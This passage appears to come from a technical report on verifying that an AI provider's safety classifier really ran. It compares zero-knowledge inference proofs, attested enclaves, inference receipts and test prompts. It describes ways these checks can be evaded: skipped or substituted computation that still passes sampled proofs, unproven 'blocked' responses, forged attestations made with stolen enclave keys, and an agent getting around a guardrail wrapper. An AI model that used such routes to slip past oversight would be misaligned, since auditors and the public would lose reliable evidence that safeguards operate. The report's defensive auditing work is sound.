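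A method called sumcheck shortens this sum. Take just two products, 2 × 4 and 3 × 5, which add up to 23. The provider draws one line through the first factors, 2 and 3, and another through the second factors, 4 and 5. These lines are 2 + t and 4 + t, which give the factors of the first product at t = 0 and those of the second at t = 1. The provider sends the product of the two lines, g(t) = t² + 6t + 8. The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 15 = 23, picks a random t, say 10, and computes g(10) = 168. The provider then only has to show that the values of the two lines at t = 10, which are 12 and 14, multiply to 168. If it had claimed a total of 24, it would have had to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. Sable picks t from about 2^124 values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

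Each round halves the number of products, so 12 rounds reduce 4,096 to one. One factor of that last product depends only on the weights, and the provider proves its value against the commitment. The other factor depends on activations from the layer below, so its value becomes the claim to prove for that layer. The proof therefore works backwards from the decision to the prompt. The auditor doesn't have to be online, because a hash of everything the provider has sent so far can replace her random choices.

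For softmax and rounding, the provider uses a table of allowed input-output pairs, as in Scaramuzza and colleagues' scheme. To show that every pair it used is in the table, the provider encodes each pair as a number x and, for a random λ, adds up 1/(λ − x) over all lookups. This total must equal the same sum over the table's rows, with each row counted as many times as the provider used it. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term to the first sum that has no match in the second.

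This argument can fail because the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime, about 2.1 billion in Sable's case. If a wrong pair appeared exactly that many times, its terms would add up to a multiple of the prime, which counts as zero. Processing a 16,384-token text with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, takes some 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30, about 1.1 billion, and proves each group with its own counts. A wrong result that exceeds the prime could also leave the right remainder, so the sums inside the model need similar care.

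### The gap between proved and served arithmetic

These proofs need exact whole numbers, while providers usually run models in floating point, which rounds the result of each operation. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can't represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. The order of additions depends on the software and on how many requests the processor handles together, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers between runs. If the difference changes one token, it can change everything the model writes afterwards.

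A provider can close the gap by serving the whole-number model, as Sable requires, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the bfloat16 model at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. The loss on practical tasks was smaller, at least for two newer Qwen3 models. Their whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

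None of these tests involved a safety classifier, so an auditor who relies on whole-number proofs should ask for the whole-number classifier's error rates.

### Proving times

zkLLM, published in 2024, was one of the first systems to prove computations by a large language model. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), to prove a computation by LLaMA-2-13B, which has 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, used the much smaller GPT-2. Song gives its time as 21.8 seconds, compared with about an hour on 128 virtual processors for an older system. Both zkLLM and zkGPT keep the weights secret. Qu and colleagues wanted to catch providers that save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one they advertise.

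Other designs have the same purpose. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) lets a provider prove each layer of a transformer's computation separately. Lagrange says its product DeepProve can prove that an output came from running a given model on a given input, while protecting the weights.

The start-up Attestable announced $20 million of seed funding in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs, which people had considered impossible. Its benchmarks are too preliminary to plan an audit around. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the benchmarks come from a single H100 GPU and that the company's technical post labels them alpha results. The post also lists a 16K-token limit on text length and whole-number matrix products as temporary restrictions.

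Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) covers the largest model in this group. It presents FlashProve, a system by Roy Rinberg and co-authors at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. FlashProve is meant to help users who can't tell whether a routing service has swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker has altered the text on its way to them. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

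According to Solberg, FlashProve generates proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 16.15 billion of its 400.7 billion weights for each token. On one H100, it processes about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each. By default, each proof covers only one output token, the most likely one after the 1,024 input tokens. This could suit a classifier that reads a whole conversation and then outputs a single "allow" or "block", but it is little use for checking a long answer.

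Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including when the model stopped and how it chose each token. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. Proving a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices.

Solberg compares systems by proving time per weight and token. For Sable, 92.5 seconds divided by 32 billion weights and 4,096 tokens gives about 0.7 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The same calculation for FlashProve, counting only the weights in use, gives about 0.6 picoseconds. Solberg found that zkLLM needs 40 to 64 times as much time as Sable, which puts it at roughly 30 picoseconds.

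| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Picoseconds per weight and token | Zero-knowledge? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | one A100 | 803 s | about 30 | yes | Song |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU | 21.8 s | | yes | Song |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100 | 111 tokens/s | about 0.6 | yes | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | about 0.7 | no | Solberg |

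The tests used different hardware, so the small gap between FlashProve and Sable means little, and newer GPUs account for part of the improvement over zkLLM. Mixture-of-experts models can also take longer than the unit suggests. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable took 6 to 11 times as long per active weight as FlashProve did on Maverick.

Sable's proofs reveal values computed from the model's hidden numbers, so they aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, and intends the current version for open models. An auditor who checked 2,995 requests a day, the number derived in the previous section for catching a 0.1% skip rate, would reach 20,000 proofs in a week. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights but works for at most 688,127 batches. If the provider in the running example proved all its 1,000,000 daily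 requests in batches of 24, it would need a new commitment after about 16 days, and someone would have to confirm that the new commitment contains the same version 7.

The auditor also needs storage and computing time. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes up about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Storing 2,995 such proofs would take roughly 420 gigabytes, and checking them on one core would take roughly 16 hours. FlashProve's proofs are much smaller, at about 19 MB per request.

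These systems are mainly for customers who check their own requests, so the verifier already knows the prompt. An outside auditor who must not read the prompt needs it hidden in a commitment, as in the three equations of the previous section. A zero-knowledge system could probably add this with little extra computation, since hashing a prompt takes much less work than running a model on it. With Sable, hiding the prompt in a commitment wouldn't be enough, because the rest of the proof could leak information about it.

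### FlashProve-Next and the provider's hidden text

Liang Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in November 2026. It leaves the provider's ordinary floating-point service in place and hides the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), the chain of thought and the activations, as well as the weights. The length of the chain of thought remains visible, because AI services already report how many reasoning tokens they used.

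The provider first publishes a model ID, which is a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. While the model answers a request, software records the inputs and outputs of its main steps. Afterwards, a separate program commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct. For each sampled step, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the error that rounding could have caused. Rounding errors can't build up from step to step because every check starts from recorded values.

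The default is 315 samples, 105 from each of three pools: reading the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. The pools are separate because generation makes up only about 5% of the computation for a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. With a single pool, a provider could generate the entire answer with a cheaper model and barely affect the total.

By the sampling formula in the previous section, the probability that 105 checks all miss a fault in half of the work is 2^−105. The probability must be this low in Song because the provider computes the hash that selects the samples, so it could change some detail and retry until it got a favourable selection. With these settings, the provider's overall chance of avoiding detection stays below 2^−40 even after 2^64 attempts. If an auditor instead supplies a random seed after the provider has committed to its record, Song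 uses 153 samples, with a weaker bound of 2^−20.

With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, on every request, and its proofs would still pass. Song chose this limit with cost-cutting in mind, since switching to a cheaper model or compressing all the weights affects far more than half of the steps as Song counts them. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the proving work. Safety auditors also worry about small changes, because a few altered tokens can turn a refusal into an answer, but Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

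Song also found that a model can produce correct steps without doing the work. For example, a matrix product whose inputs are all zero is correct but trivial. In one test, a model skipped 38% of its computation, but only about 0.01% of the computation appeared wrong. Song then counted a step as bad if the steps feeding into it were bad, which brought nearly all of the computation in that test above the threshold. Song cites the Hollow-LLM result, from a 2026 paper by Gong, Liu and Li, for the general point that a valid proof shows consistency with the committed weights but doesn't show that a model of the advertised scale did the work.

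In the main test, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, handled a request with an 11-token hidden system prompt and a 15-token user prompt. It wrote 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer. The proof took 3,878 seconds to generate on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as producing the answer, and 12 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving time was about 43,000 picoseconds per weight and token, tens of thousands of times Sable's figure. This unit is unfavourable to FlashProve-Next here, because FlashProve-Next makes the same number of checks regardless of model size or reply length.

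A later version cut the time to about 570 seconds on a stronger GPU with 153 samples, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer. Those runs contained no hidden reasoning, and Song has not finished proving that the new version is zero-knowledge. In a separate test with fewer samples, the new version accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 forms of cheating and tampering that Song tried, including altered weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. To keep proving from using more compute than serving, Song suggests proving at most 1% of responses. In the running example, that would be up to 10,000 requests a day, more than three times the 2,995 the auditor needs.

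The most important limit for a safety layer is that the first version of FlashProve-Next leaves external classifiers outside the proof. If version 7 is a separate model that screens requests, a valid proof of the main model's answer doesn't show that version 7 ran. The system also accepts an empty answer with a public code indicating that an external classifier blocked the request, without any proof that it did. Song notes that a provider can cover such a classifier by committing to it under a separate model ID. The auditor would then need proofs for both models, and evidence that they received the same prompt and that the provider acted on the classifier's decision.

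### Information in a missing proof

Even if every proof is zero-knowledge, a missing proof can leak information. Suppose one honest response in 2^20, or about a million, has a rounding error just outside the permitted range, so the provider can't prove it. Whether this happens depends on the activations, and therefore on the hidden prompt and the chain of thought. Song shows that someone who sends about a million requests and notes which ones lack a proof can gain a real advantage in distinguishing two possible versions of the hidden material. The provider in the running example handles that many requests in a day.

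Declaring an outage whenever a proof fails reveals the same information as the failure. The auditor also can't excuse missing proofs, because a provider that skipped the check would have no proof either.

Song derives the permitted error from declared rounding limits for the hardware and software, so that an honest response always passes. In tests on five models, about 3.8 million individual checks produced no false rejections. The guarantee depends on the declared limits being right, but a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used software library, broke them in 2,268 of 3,024 checks on two types of matrix product during prompt processing. Song doesn't claim strict zero knowledge when the limits fail.

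A classifier could leak information about a prompt in a similar way if the provider ran the classifier in floating point but generated proofs for an integer version. The auditor could then infer from a missing proof that the user's prompt had probably scored close to the threshold, even though she never saw the prompt.

### Estimated cost of proving only the classifier

An auditor who only wants to know whether version 7 ran doesn't need a proof of the main model. The following comparison is estimated from Sable's 0.7 picoseconds, not measured. It assumes that version 7 has 1 billion weights, the main model uses 100 billion weights per token, and each processes 1,000 tokens per request.

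| | Classifier only | Main model |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per request | 0.7 seconds | 70 seconds |
| GPUs needed to prove all 1,000,000 daily requests | about 8 | about 800 |
| Cost of proving them all, at Solberg's GPU price | about $490 a day | about $49,000 a day |
| Cost of proving a sample of 2,995 | about $1.50 a day | about $150 a day |

The real costs would be higher. Every proof has a fixed overhead, which makes up a larger share of the cost for a small classifier, and the main model also has to process its chain of thought and its answer. Sable's price doesn't include zero knowledge, although FlashProve's speed suggests that including it need not raise the price much. Even if the estimate for the classifier is ten times too low, proving the daily sample would cost about $15.

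Proving only the classifier's decision saves much less computation if the classifier uses the main model's activations, as some of OpenAI's do. Even if the classifier is tiny, the proof has to show that the activations came from the given prompt, so it has to cover the main model's computation up to the layer the classifier uses. For a layer halfway up, that takes about half as much computation as proving the whole main model. This gives a provider that expects outside audits a reason to keep at least one classifier that works on text alone.

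### Judging a request without decrypting it

Homomorphic encryption instead lets an outside service help make the safety decision without being able to read the request. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) built such a system, SealCall, in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*. It checks the actions of AI agents, which use tools such as email and calendars on a user's behalf. Luo and colleagues call the outside service an auditor, but the service judges requests instead of checking a provider's claims, so it works more like a safety layer run by another company.

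One of their examples is an office agent that may read internal price lists but has instructions to send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge a proposed email, the service needs the instructions, the recipient, the content and its source. Sending this information in plain text would expose internal costs and customer names to the service even if the email never went out.

SealCall divides the work among three domains. The agent runs in the first and proposes an action. The second belongs to the user and contains a trusted controller, which holds the decryption key and decides whether the action goes ahead. The third is the outside service, which handles only encrypted data.

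For each proposed action, the controller selects the relevant history and combines it with the task and the action in an embedding, such as a list of 256 numbers. It encrypts the list with CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption for approximate arithmetic. The service compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns an encrypted similarity score for each. The controller decrypts the scores and compares the highest with a threshold. Before releasing the action, it checks that neither the action nor the relevant circumstances have changed since it sent the request.

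Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed tool calls from public records of agents at work, and it reached a mean F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines the share of flagged calls that are unsafe with the share of unsafe calls that are flagged; if both were 84%, the score would be 0.840. In a separate test, the encrypted and unencrypted calculations led to the same decision in all 760 comparisons, so the encryption wasn't the source of the errors. Scoring took 0.176 seconds on average with 256 numbers and 16 unsafe examples.

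The service can run that fast because it does very little computation. Comparing one list of 256 numbers with 16 others takes 4,096 multiplications, while the billion-weight classifier above needs about a trillion. The controller does all the language processing on readable text before encrypting anything. SealCall therefore doesn't show that a service could run a full classifier on encrypted prompts at a tolerable speed.

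Its privacy guarantee assumes that the service follows the protocol, though the service may try to learn what it can from the data it receives. The service doesn't prove its answers, so if it returned low scores for everything, the controller couldn't detect this cryptographically. The service can also see the timing and number of requests. A controller could work out the encrypted examples from the scores if it chose its queries to do so. Luo and colleagues accept this risk because they trust the controller, and say that protecting a company's examples from the controller would take a protocol that reveals less.

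Trusting the user's controller makes sense when users want protection from their own agents' mistakes or from instructions hidden in a web page an agent reads. It makes much less sense when the public wants protection from the user, because someone seeking weapons advice could run a controller that ignores the score. If the provider ran the controller instead, it would see the plain text, and an auditor would again need proof that the provider had acted on the score.

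A dishonest service may be the easier problem to solve. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes two ways to verify a computation using a privacy mechanism that is already in place. One uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly process data that none of them can read alone. This method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method available for comparison on a single pass through Llama-2-7B. The protocols don't offer the same guarantees as a zero-knowledge proof, though they withstood many kinds of attack.

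## Attested hardware in experiments and in service

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, avoids most of the computational overhead of cryptographic proofs. It can run a classifier at close to normal speed and sign a short statement about what it ran. But the auditor has to trust the company that made the hardware and everyone with physical access to it.

### From launch to signature

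To attest version 7, the provider writes a program called the wrapper, which carries all messages between the user and the main model and runs the classifier on them. The provider publishes the wrapper's source code. If compiling the same code always gives the same file, anyone can compute the measurement that the hardware should record when the wrapper starts.

When a prompt arrives, the wrapper runs version 7 and releases or blocks the answer. The platform then signs the measurement together with a hash of the prompt and the answer, and a verifier checks the signature and both values.

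The signature alone shows only that a program with this measurement supplied this hash. To conclude that version 7 checked the prompt, someone competent has to read the code and confirm that no answer can reach the user without passing the classifier. The wrapper that runs the classifier also controls what leaves the enclave, so if the code passes that inspection, the attestation also covers enforcement, which the zero-knowledge scheme left out.

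### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built such a system, Proof-of-Guardrail, in March 2026. It is meant to catch developers who advertise that their AI agent uses a well-known open-source filter, or guardrail, but skip it, misconfigure it or run an altered version. Users can't inspect the agent because its instructions are the developer's trade secret. The measured wrapper therefore contains only the guardrail, and the developer loads the agent afterwards as secret input. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.

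The experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran on an Amazon server with Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3 and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

Jin and colleagues then simulated tampering. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with an altered line of guardrail code, all 100 with an altered byte in the attestation, and all 100 with an altered response. These trials confirm that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but they don't test whether the enclave can withstand an attack.

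| Step | In the enclave | Without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 547 ms | 421 ms |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms |
| Agent's response in the same test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms |
| Creating an attestation | 98 ms | |
| Checking an attestation | 5 ms | |

The Llama Guard check took about 30% longer in the enclave, mainly because of encryption and the extra software that carries network traffic in and out. The percentage is rough because times varied between requests, with standard deviations above 200 ms. At 98 ms each, attestations for all 1,000,000 daily requests in the running example would take one machine about 27 hours, so two machines could keep up.

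The enclave needed a server costing $0.192 an hour. This is 18.5 times the price of the $0.0104 server that could run the agent without an enclave, but still less than $5 a day. The larger machine is necessary because Nitro Enclaves require the whole guardrail system, including a Linux kernel, to fit in memory. The $0.192 excludes the guardrail model's computation, which ran elsewhere.

The wrapper sent each text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to many models. The attestation proves that the measured code made the call and acted on the reply, but not which model replied. The wrapper can confirm that it reached the genuine service, but the attestation would look the same if the service had substituted a smaller model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

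Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't hide the prompt from the developer, who usually runs the account through which users reach the agent. It also doesn't suit an auditor who must not read prompts. The auditor can check the signature and the measurement, but needs the exact text of the prompt and the answer to recompute the full hash.

The public demonstration is a bot on the messaging service Telegram, and the hash covers only its answer. A user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the bot advised against it and attested its advice. The attestation doesn't show which question the bot was answering, so someone could present an answer like "yes, that dose is safe" as the reply to a different question, which could be dangerous.

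Because the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can also study it for ways to defeat it. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might get around the wrapper, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions. Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 0.54, so even an honest developer's attested check would miss nearly half of the unsafe content.

### Attestable Audits

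A provider can attest its classifier without publishing it. The wrapper's code can be public while the classifier's weights stay secret, as long as the wrapper hashes the weights when it loads them and includes the hash in the data that the platform signs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to let an auditor test a model without seeing it or showing the test questions to its owner.

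A fresh enclave generates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public one. After checking this attestation, the provider encrypts and uploads its model, and the auditor does the same with her test program and questions. Only the enclave can decrypt these files. It runs the test and outputs a single overall score. An attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model, test program and questions then goes into a public log. Later, another enclave can serve the same model to users and attach to each answer an attestation covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

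The questions stay secret from the provider, unlike in Luck and colleagues' commit-sample-prove method, so the auditor could reuse them on version 8. The score would still mean little if the provider had obtained the questions another way.

Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, in a Nitro enclave on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of ordinary processor cores, so isolation slowed the model by about 10%. Using the enclave roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine.

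Most of the slowdown came from running the model without a GPU. The GPU processed 202 tokens per second. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes about nine minutes. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in TEE support could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

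To save memory, they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, which also had more room for text. The share of toxic outputs was similar, at 2.4% for the compressed model and 2.6% for the uncompressed one. The protocol lets a provider audit a compressed model and then serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the full one. An auditor of a safety classifier should probably refuse this, since a compressed classifier, like a whole-number version, can classify borderline prompts differently from the full one.

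Jin and colleagues note that their method spares developers from rerunning a full audit, because developers can adopt a guardrail that others have already tested. The two methods could also work together. An audit in an enclave would measure version 7's error rate on the auditor's questions, and attestations for individual requests would show that a classifier with the same hash was in use.

### A common format for receipts

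An auditor who checks several providers would benefit from receipts in one format. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes one for AI models that run in TEEs. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It isn't a standard, and the July version expires in January 2027.

The enclave creates a signing key when it starts, and the hardware attests to the public half of the key. The enclave signs a receipt for each request with this key. A receipt contains hashes of the model's files, the request, the response and the hardware's attestation, along with the enclave's measurements, the time, a sequence number and a policy version. Receipts are typically smaller than a kilobyte, so a million a day would take up less than a gigabyte.

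The signature proves that the enclave's software made these statements, and Tsyrulnikov examines which of them others can confirm. A user who has her prompt can recompute the request hash. A verifier can compare the model hash with a known value and the measurements with the hardware's attestation. But nobody can independently check the time or the policy version. If a receipt lists policy version 7, an auditor still needs to find out from the measured code or the model hash whether that version was in use.

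The format has several other gaps that matter for a safety layer:

- It has no field for a decision such as "allow" or "block". Tsyrulnikov refers to separate work on recording refusals, and IETF's *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (2026), another draft, ties an outcome to the hash of a request.
- The hardware's attestation usually dates from when the enclave started. It doesn't prove when a particular request ran.
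- The receipt covers only the TEE on the main processor, even if the model runs on a GPU with a TEE of its own.
- A missing receipt can go unnoticed. Gaps in the sequence numbers may reveal some omissions, but the numbers restart with the software, so the coverage claim still needs an independent count of requests.

Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, tried the format on three cloud platforms in February 2026. So far its software fully links receipts to the hardware only on Nitro Enclaves. On the other two, Tsyrulnikov treats the receipts as signed logs, not as proof that a TEE produced them.

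### What a hash hides

AIR receipts contain no readable text from prompts, but their plain hashes let anyone confirm a guess at a short or predictable prompt. An employer who obtains a worker's receipt could hash a million likely medical questions and check for a match in about a second on an ordinary computer.

A commitment prevents this with its secret random value, also called a salt. With a 128-bit salt, the employer would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for every question on the list. At a trillion attempts per second, each question would take about 10¹⁹ years.

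The salt has to stay secret, so it can't be in the receipt. Tsyrulnikov suggests that the salt could be the nonce, a number a verifier sends with the request to make sure the receipt is new. But AIR receipts carry the nonce in readable form, so anyone with the whole receipt could go back to guessing. A random value kept outside the receipt avoids this.

Responses need a salt too. If the provider sends the same refusal message to everyone it blocks, all those receipts contain the same response hash, and an outsider who has received one refusal can recognise the others.

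The disadvantage is that someone who has only the prompt can no longer check the hash. In an audit, the user's software could send the prompt and the salt to the enclave, which would compute the commitment, run version 7, and sign the commitment together with the decision. The auditor could then check, without seeing the prompt, nearly the same statement as in the three equations of the zero-knowledge scheme, though she would rely on the hardware instead of a mathematical proof. In a dispute, the user could still reveal the prompt and the salt.

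Even with salts, an observer can link an enclave's receipts to each other, because the enclave signs them all with the same key.

### Private inference services

Apple and Google already use attested hardware in large consumer services to keep users' data private. Their documentation therefore covers who can read a prompt in much more detail than whether a filter examined it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Private Cloud Compute* describes its original 2024 design. Apple publishes measurements of all the server software in a log, and it can't remove an entry unnoticed. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the software itself, up to 90 days after it enters the log, so researchers can examine it and check that it matches the log.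 They can also run a nearly identical copy of the server software on their own Macs.

Apple doesn't say where its safety filters run. If one runs on these servers, its code has to be in the published software, where a researcher could find it. A filter on the user's own device would be outside this system.

Google's Private AI Compute runs at least part of its safety layer in enclaves, and so inside the attested boundary. The service supports features on Google's Pixel phones, such as summarising recordings (Google, *Private AI Compute*). Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report on a review by the security firm NCC Group, which Google hired for 100 person-days of work. A request goes from the phone through a front-end server to Google's own AI chips. The answer then passes through the enclaves' "AI Safety Modules", which check that it complies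 with Google's policies and contains no copyrighted material.

Outsiders can verify much less about Google's service than about Apple's. At the time of the review, Google published hashes of the server programs but not the programs themselves, so an outsider could learn that a program had changed but not what the filter inside it did. The servers check each other's attestations against internal reference values, according to Google's technical brief. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and to make more of the software available. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026) still judged Google's assurances difficult to verify because the code was closed and no binary was available to inspect.

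Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee. Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for example by authorising a modified front-end server. The researchers considered this unavoidable, because a company that designs the chips can always build in a way to extract data. If the design were used to audit a safety layer, Google could likewise authorise a version without the filter.

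Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, in enclaves. In the design Meta published in 2025, the user's app checks the enclave's measurement against a ledger kept by another company, which makes it harder for Meta to run different software for one user. As with Apple's log, an auditor can learn about a safety filter from a listed measurement only if the filter is part of the measured software and someone can inspect that software.

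Anthropic has published a design, but not a service that outsiders could check. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which it wrote with the security company Pattern Labs, distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that runs the computers. A system can protect the data, the model or both. In this design, a system can let the data's owner verify which software handles her data, but it doesn't have to. If she can't verify this, she has to trust the model's owner as well as the company that runs the computers. *OpenPcc* calls the paper a high-level overview without an implementation that anyone could deploy.

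If a provider built such a system to keep prompts private, any classifier that reads prompts on its servers would also have to run inside the enclave, so that the prompts never leave it. Attestation would then cover the classifier with little extra work. AI companies also have their own reason to use enclaves. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that anyone trying to steal the model's weights would have to break the same protections that guard users' queries.

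### Monitoring for abuse without reading requests

Providers usually investigate abuse by having an employee read the flagged conversation, which a private inference service is designed to prevent. A classifier in the enclave can still block an answer without any person seeing it, as Google's safety modules can, and the enclave can report totals. Apple's servers have no general logging system and release only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance. Such a server could report that it blocked 2,000 requests without releasing the requests themselves.

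This prevents the provider's staff from looking at harmful requests that the classifier missed, or using them to train version 8. It also makes a persistent offender hard to recognise. Apple, for example, deletes users' data after each response, authorises requests with single-use credentials that don't identify the user, and sends them through an outside company that hides the user's internet address. A filter that checks each request in isolation works only if the harm is visible within a single request.

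As a compromise, a provider could have the enclave release flagged requests to human reviewers under a fixed rule. The rule would be part of the measured code, so the provider couldn't loosen it without changing the measurement, and users' devices could refuse to connect to a version that wasn't in the public log. But users would have to accept that strangers might read some of their harmless messages. If the enclave released every blocked request, reviewers would read about 820 harmless ones a day at Llama Guard 3's error rate. Releasing a request only after several flags from the same user would reduce that number, but the enclave would have to track users across requests.

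### Whom the auditor has to trust

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the person who controls the data. For example, customers of Microsoft's cloud can rely on Intel to keep Microsoft out of their data. This separation is weaker in some of the systems above. Amazon runs the servers behind Nitro Enclaves and signs the enclaves' attestations. Google designs its AI chips, operates them and decides which software they may run.

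An attestation is reliable only if the chip maker designed the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys secret. The firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, must also be free of known flaws, and the enclave must not be in a debugging mode that lets the operator look inside. Tsyrulnikov requires verifiers to reject debugging modes and outdated firmware before they rely on a receipt in production. The cloud operator must also keep intruders away from the machines and not tamper with them itself.

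In 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploited physical access: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the last of which came from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere. The attacks broke the assumption that encrypted memory stays secret from someone who can attach a device to the server's memory connection. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two affected an older generation of its server processors, and TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer ones. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail as cheap, simple and effective against the latest TEEs from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

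For an auditor, the most serious result is that attackers could obtain attestation keys. SecurityWeek reports that attackers with these keys can run AI workloads without any TEE protection, even where Nvidia's GPU protection should apply. A provider with a stolen key could sign a statement that version 7 had run when it hadn't. The auditor couldn't catch this by checking more requests, because every forged attestation would have a valid signature.

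Intel replied that its technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. This position is reasonable when a customer rents a server in a guarded building and worries about hackers. It is much less reassuring in a safety audit, because a provider that wants to fake an attestation may own the building. Auditors should therefore trust attestations more when another company houses the machines, since the provider would need that company's help, or a stolen key, to forge them.

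Apple included physical attacks in its threat model from the start. It photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each machine, has an outside observer monitor part of the process, and prevents attackers from steering a chosen user's requests to a compromised server. The last measure protects individual users' privacy, but it wouldn't stop a compromised server from skipping the classifier on the requests it received.

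In June 2026, Apple began extending its service to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple doesn't rely on TEEs alone there. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every machine in the fleet. For components that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge it. Google Cloud says that the software on the host machines is open source. Apple was introducing these protections gradually over the summer.

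To avoid depending on one vendor, Schnabl and colleagues instead suggest running the same audit separately on several vendors' hardware. Each party can then rely on the attestation it trusts most. This makes the result harder to fake, but it puts the model and the test questions at greater risk, because both are now on every platform and a flaw in any one platform could expose them.

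## Test queries, spot checks and hardware telemetry

An auditor with an ordinary account can start testing today by sending her own prompts, which expose no user's text. Proofs and attestations require the provider to build something first.

### Test prompts and the declared policy

Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 harmful prompts that version 7 should block under the provider's policy, and 1,000 harmless ones that it should allow. If the service blocks 540 of the harmful prompts, she can say with 95% confidence that it catches between about 51% and 57% of prompts of that kind. She can estimate the rate of wrongful refusals from the harmless prompts. She can use both rates to check the quality claim directly, without relying on the provider's log or a chip maker's key.

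An auditor can't tell from a refusal alone which part of the system produced it. The main model may refuse because of its training even if no classifier ran. The auditor can distinguish a model refusal from a classifier block only if the provider labels its blocks, as Anthropic does for Fable 5 by attaching a reason to the failed request.

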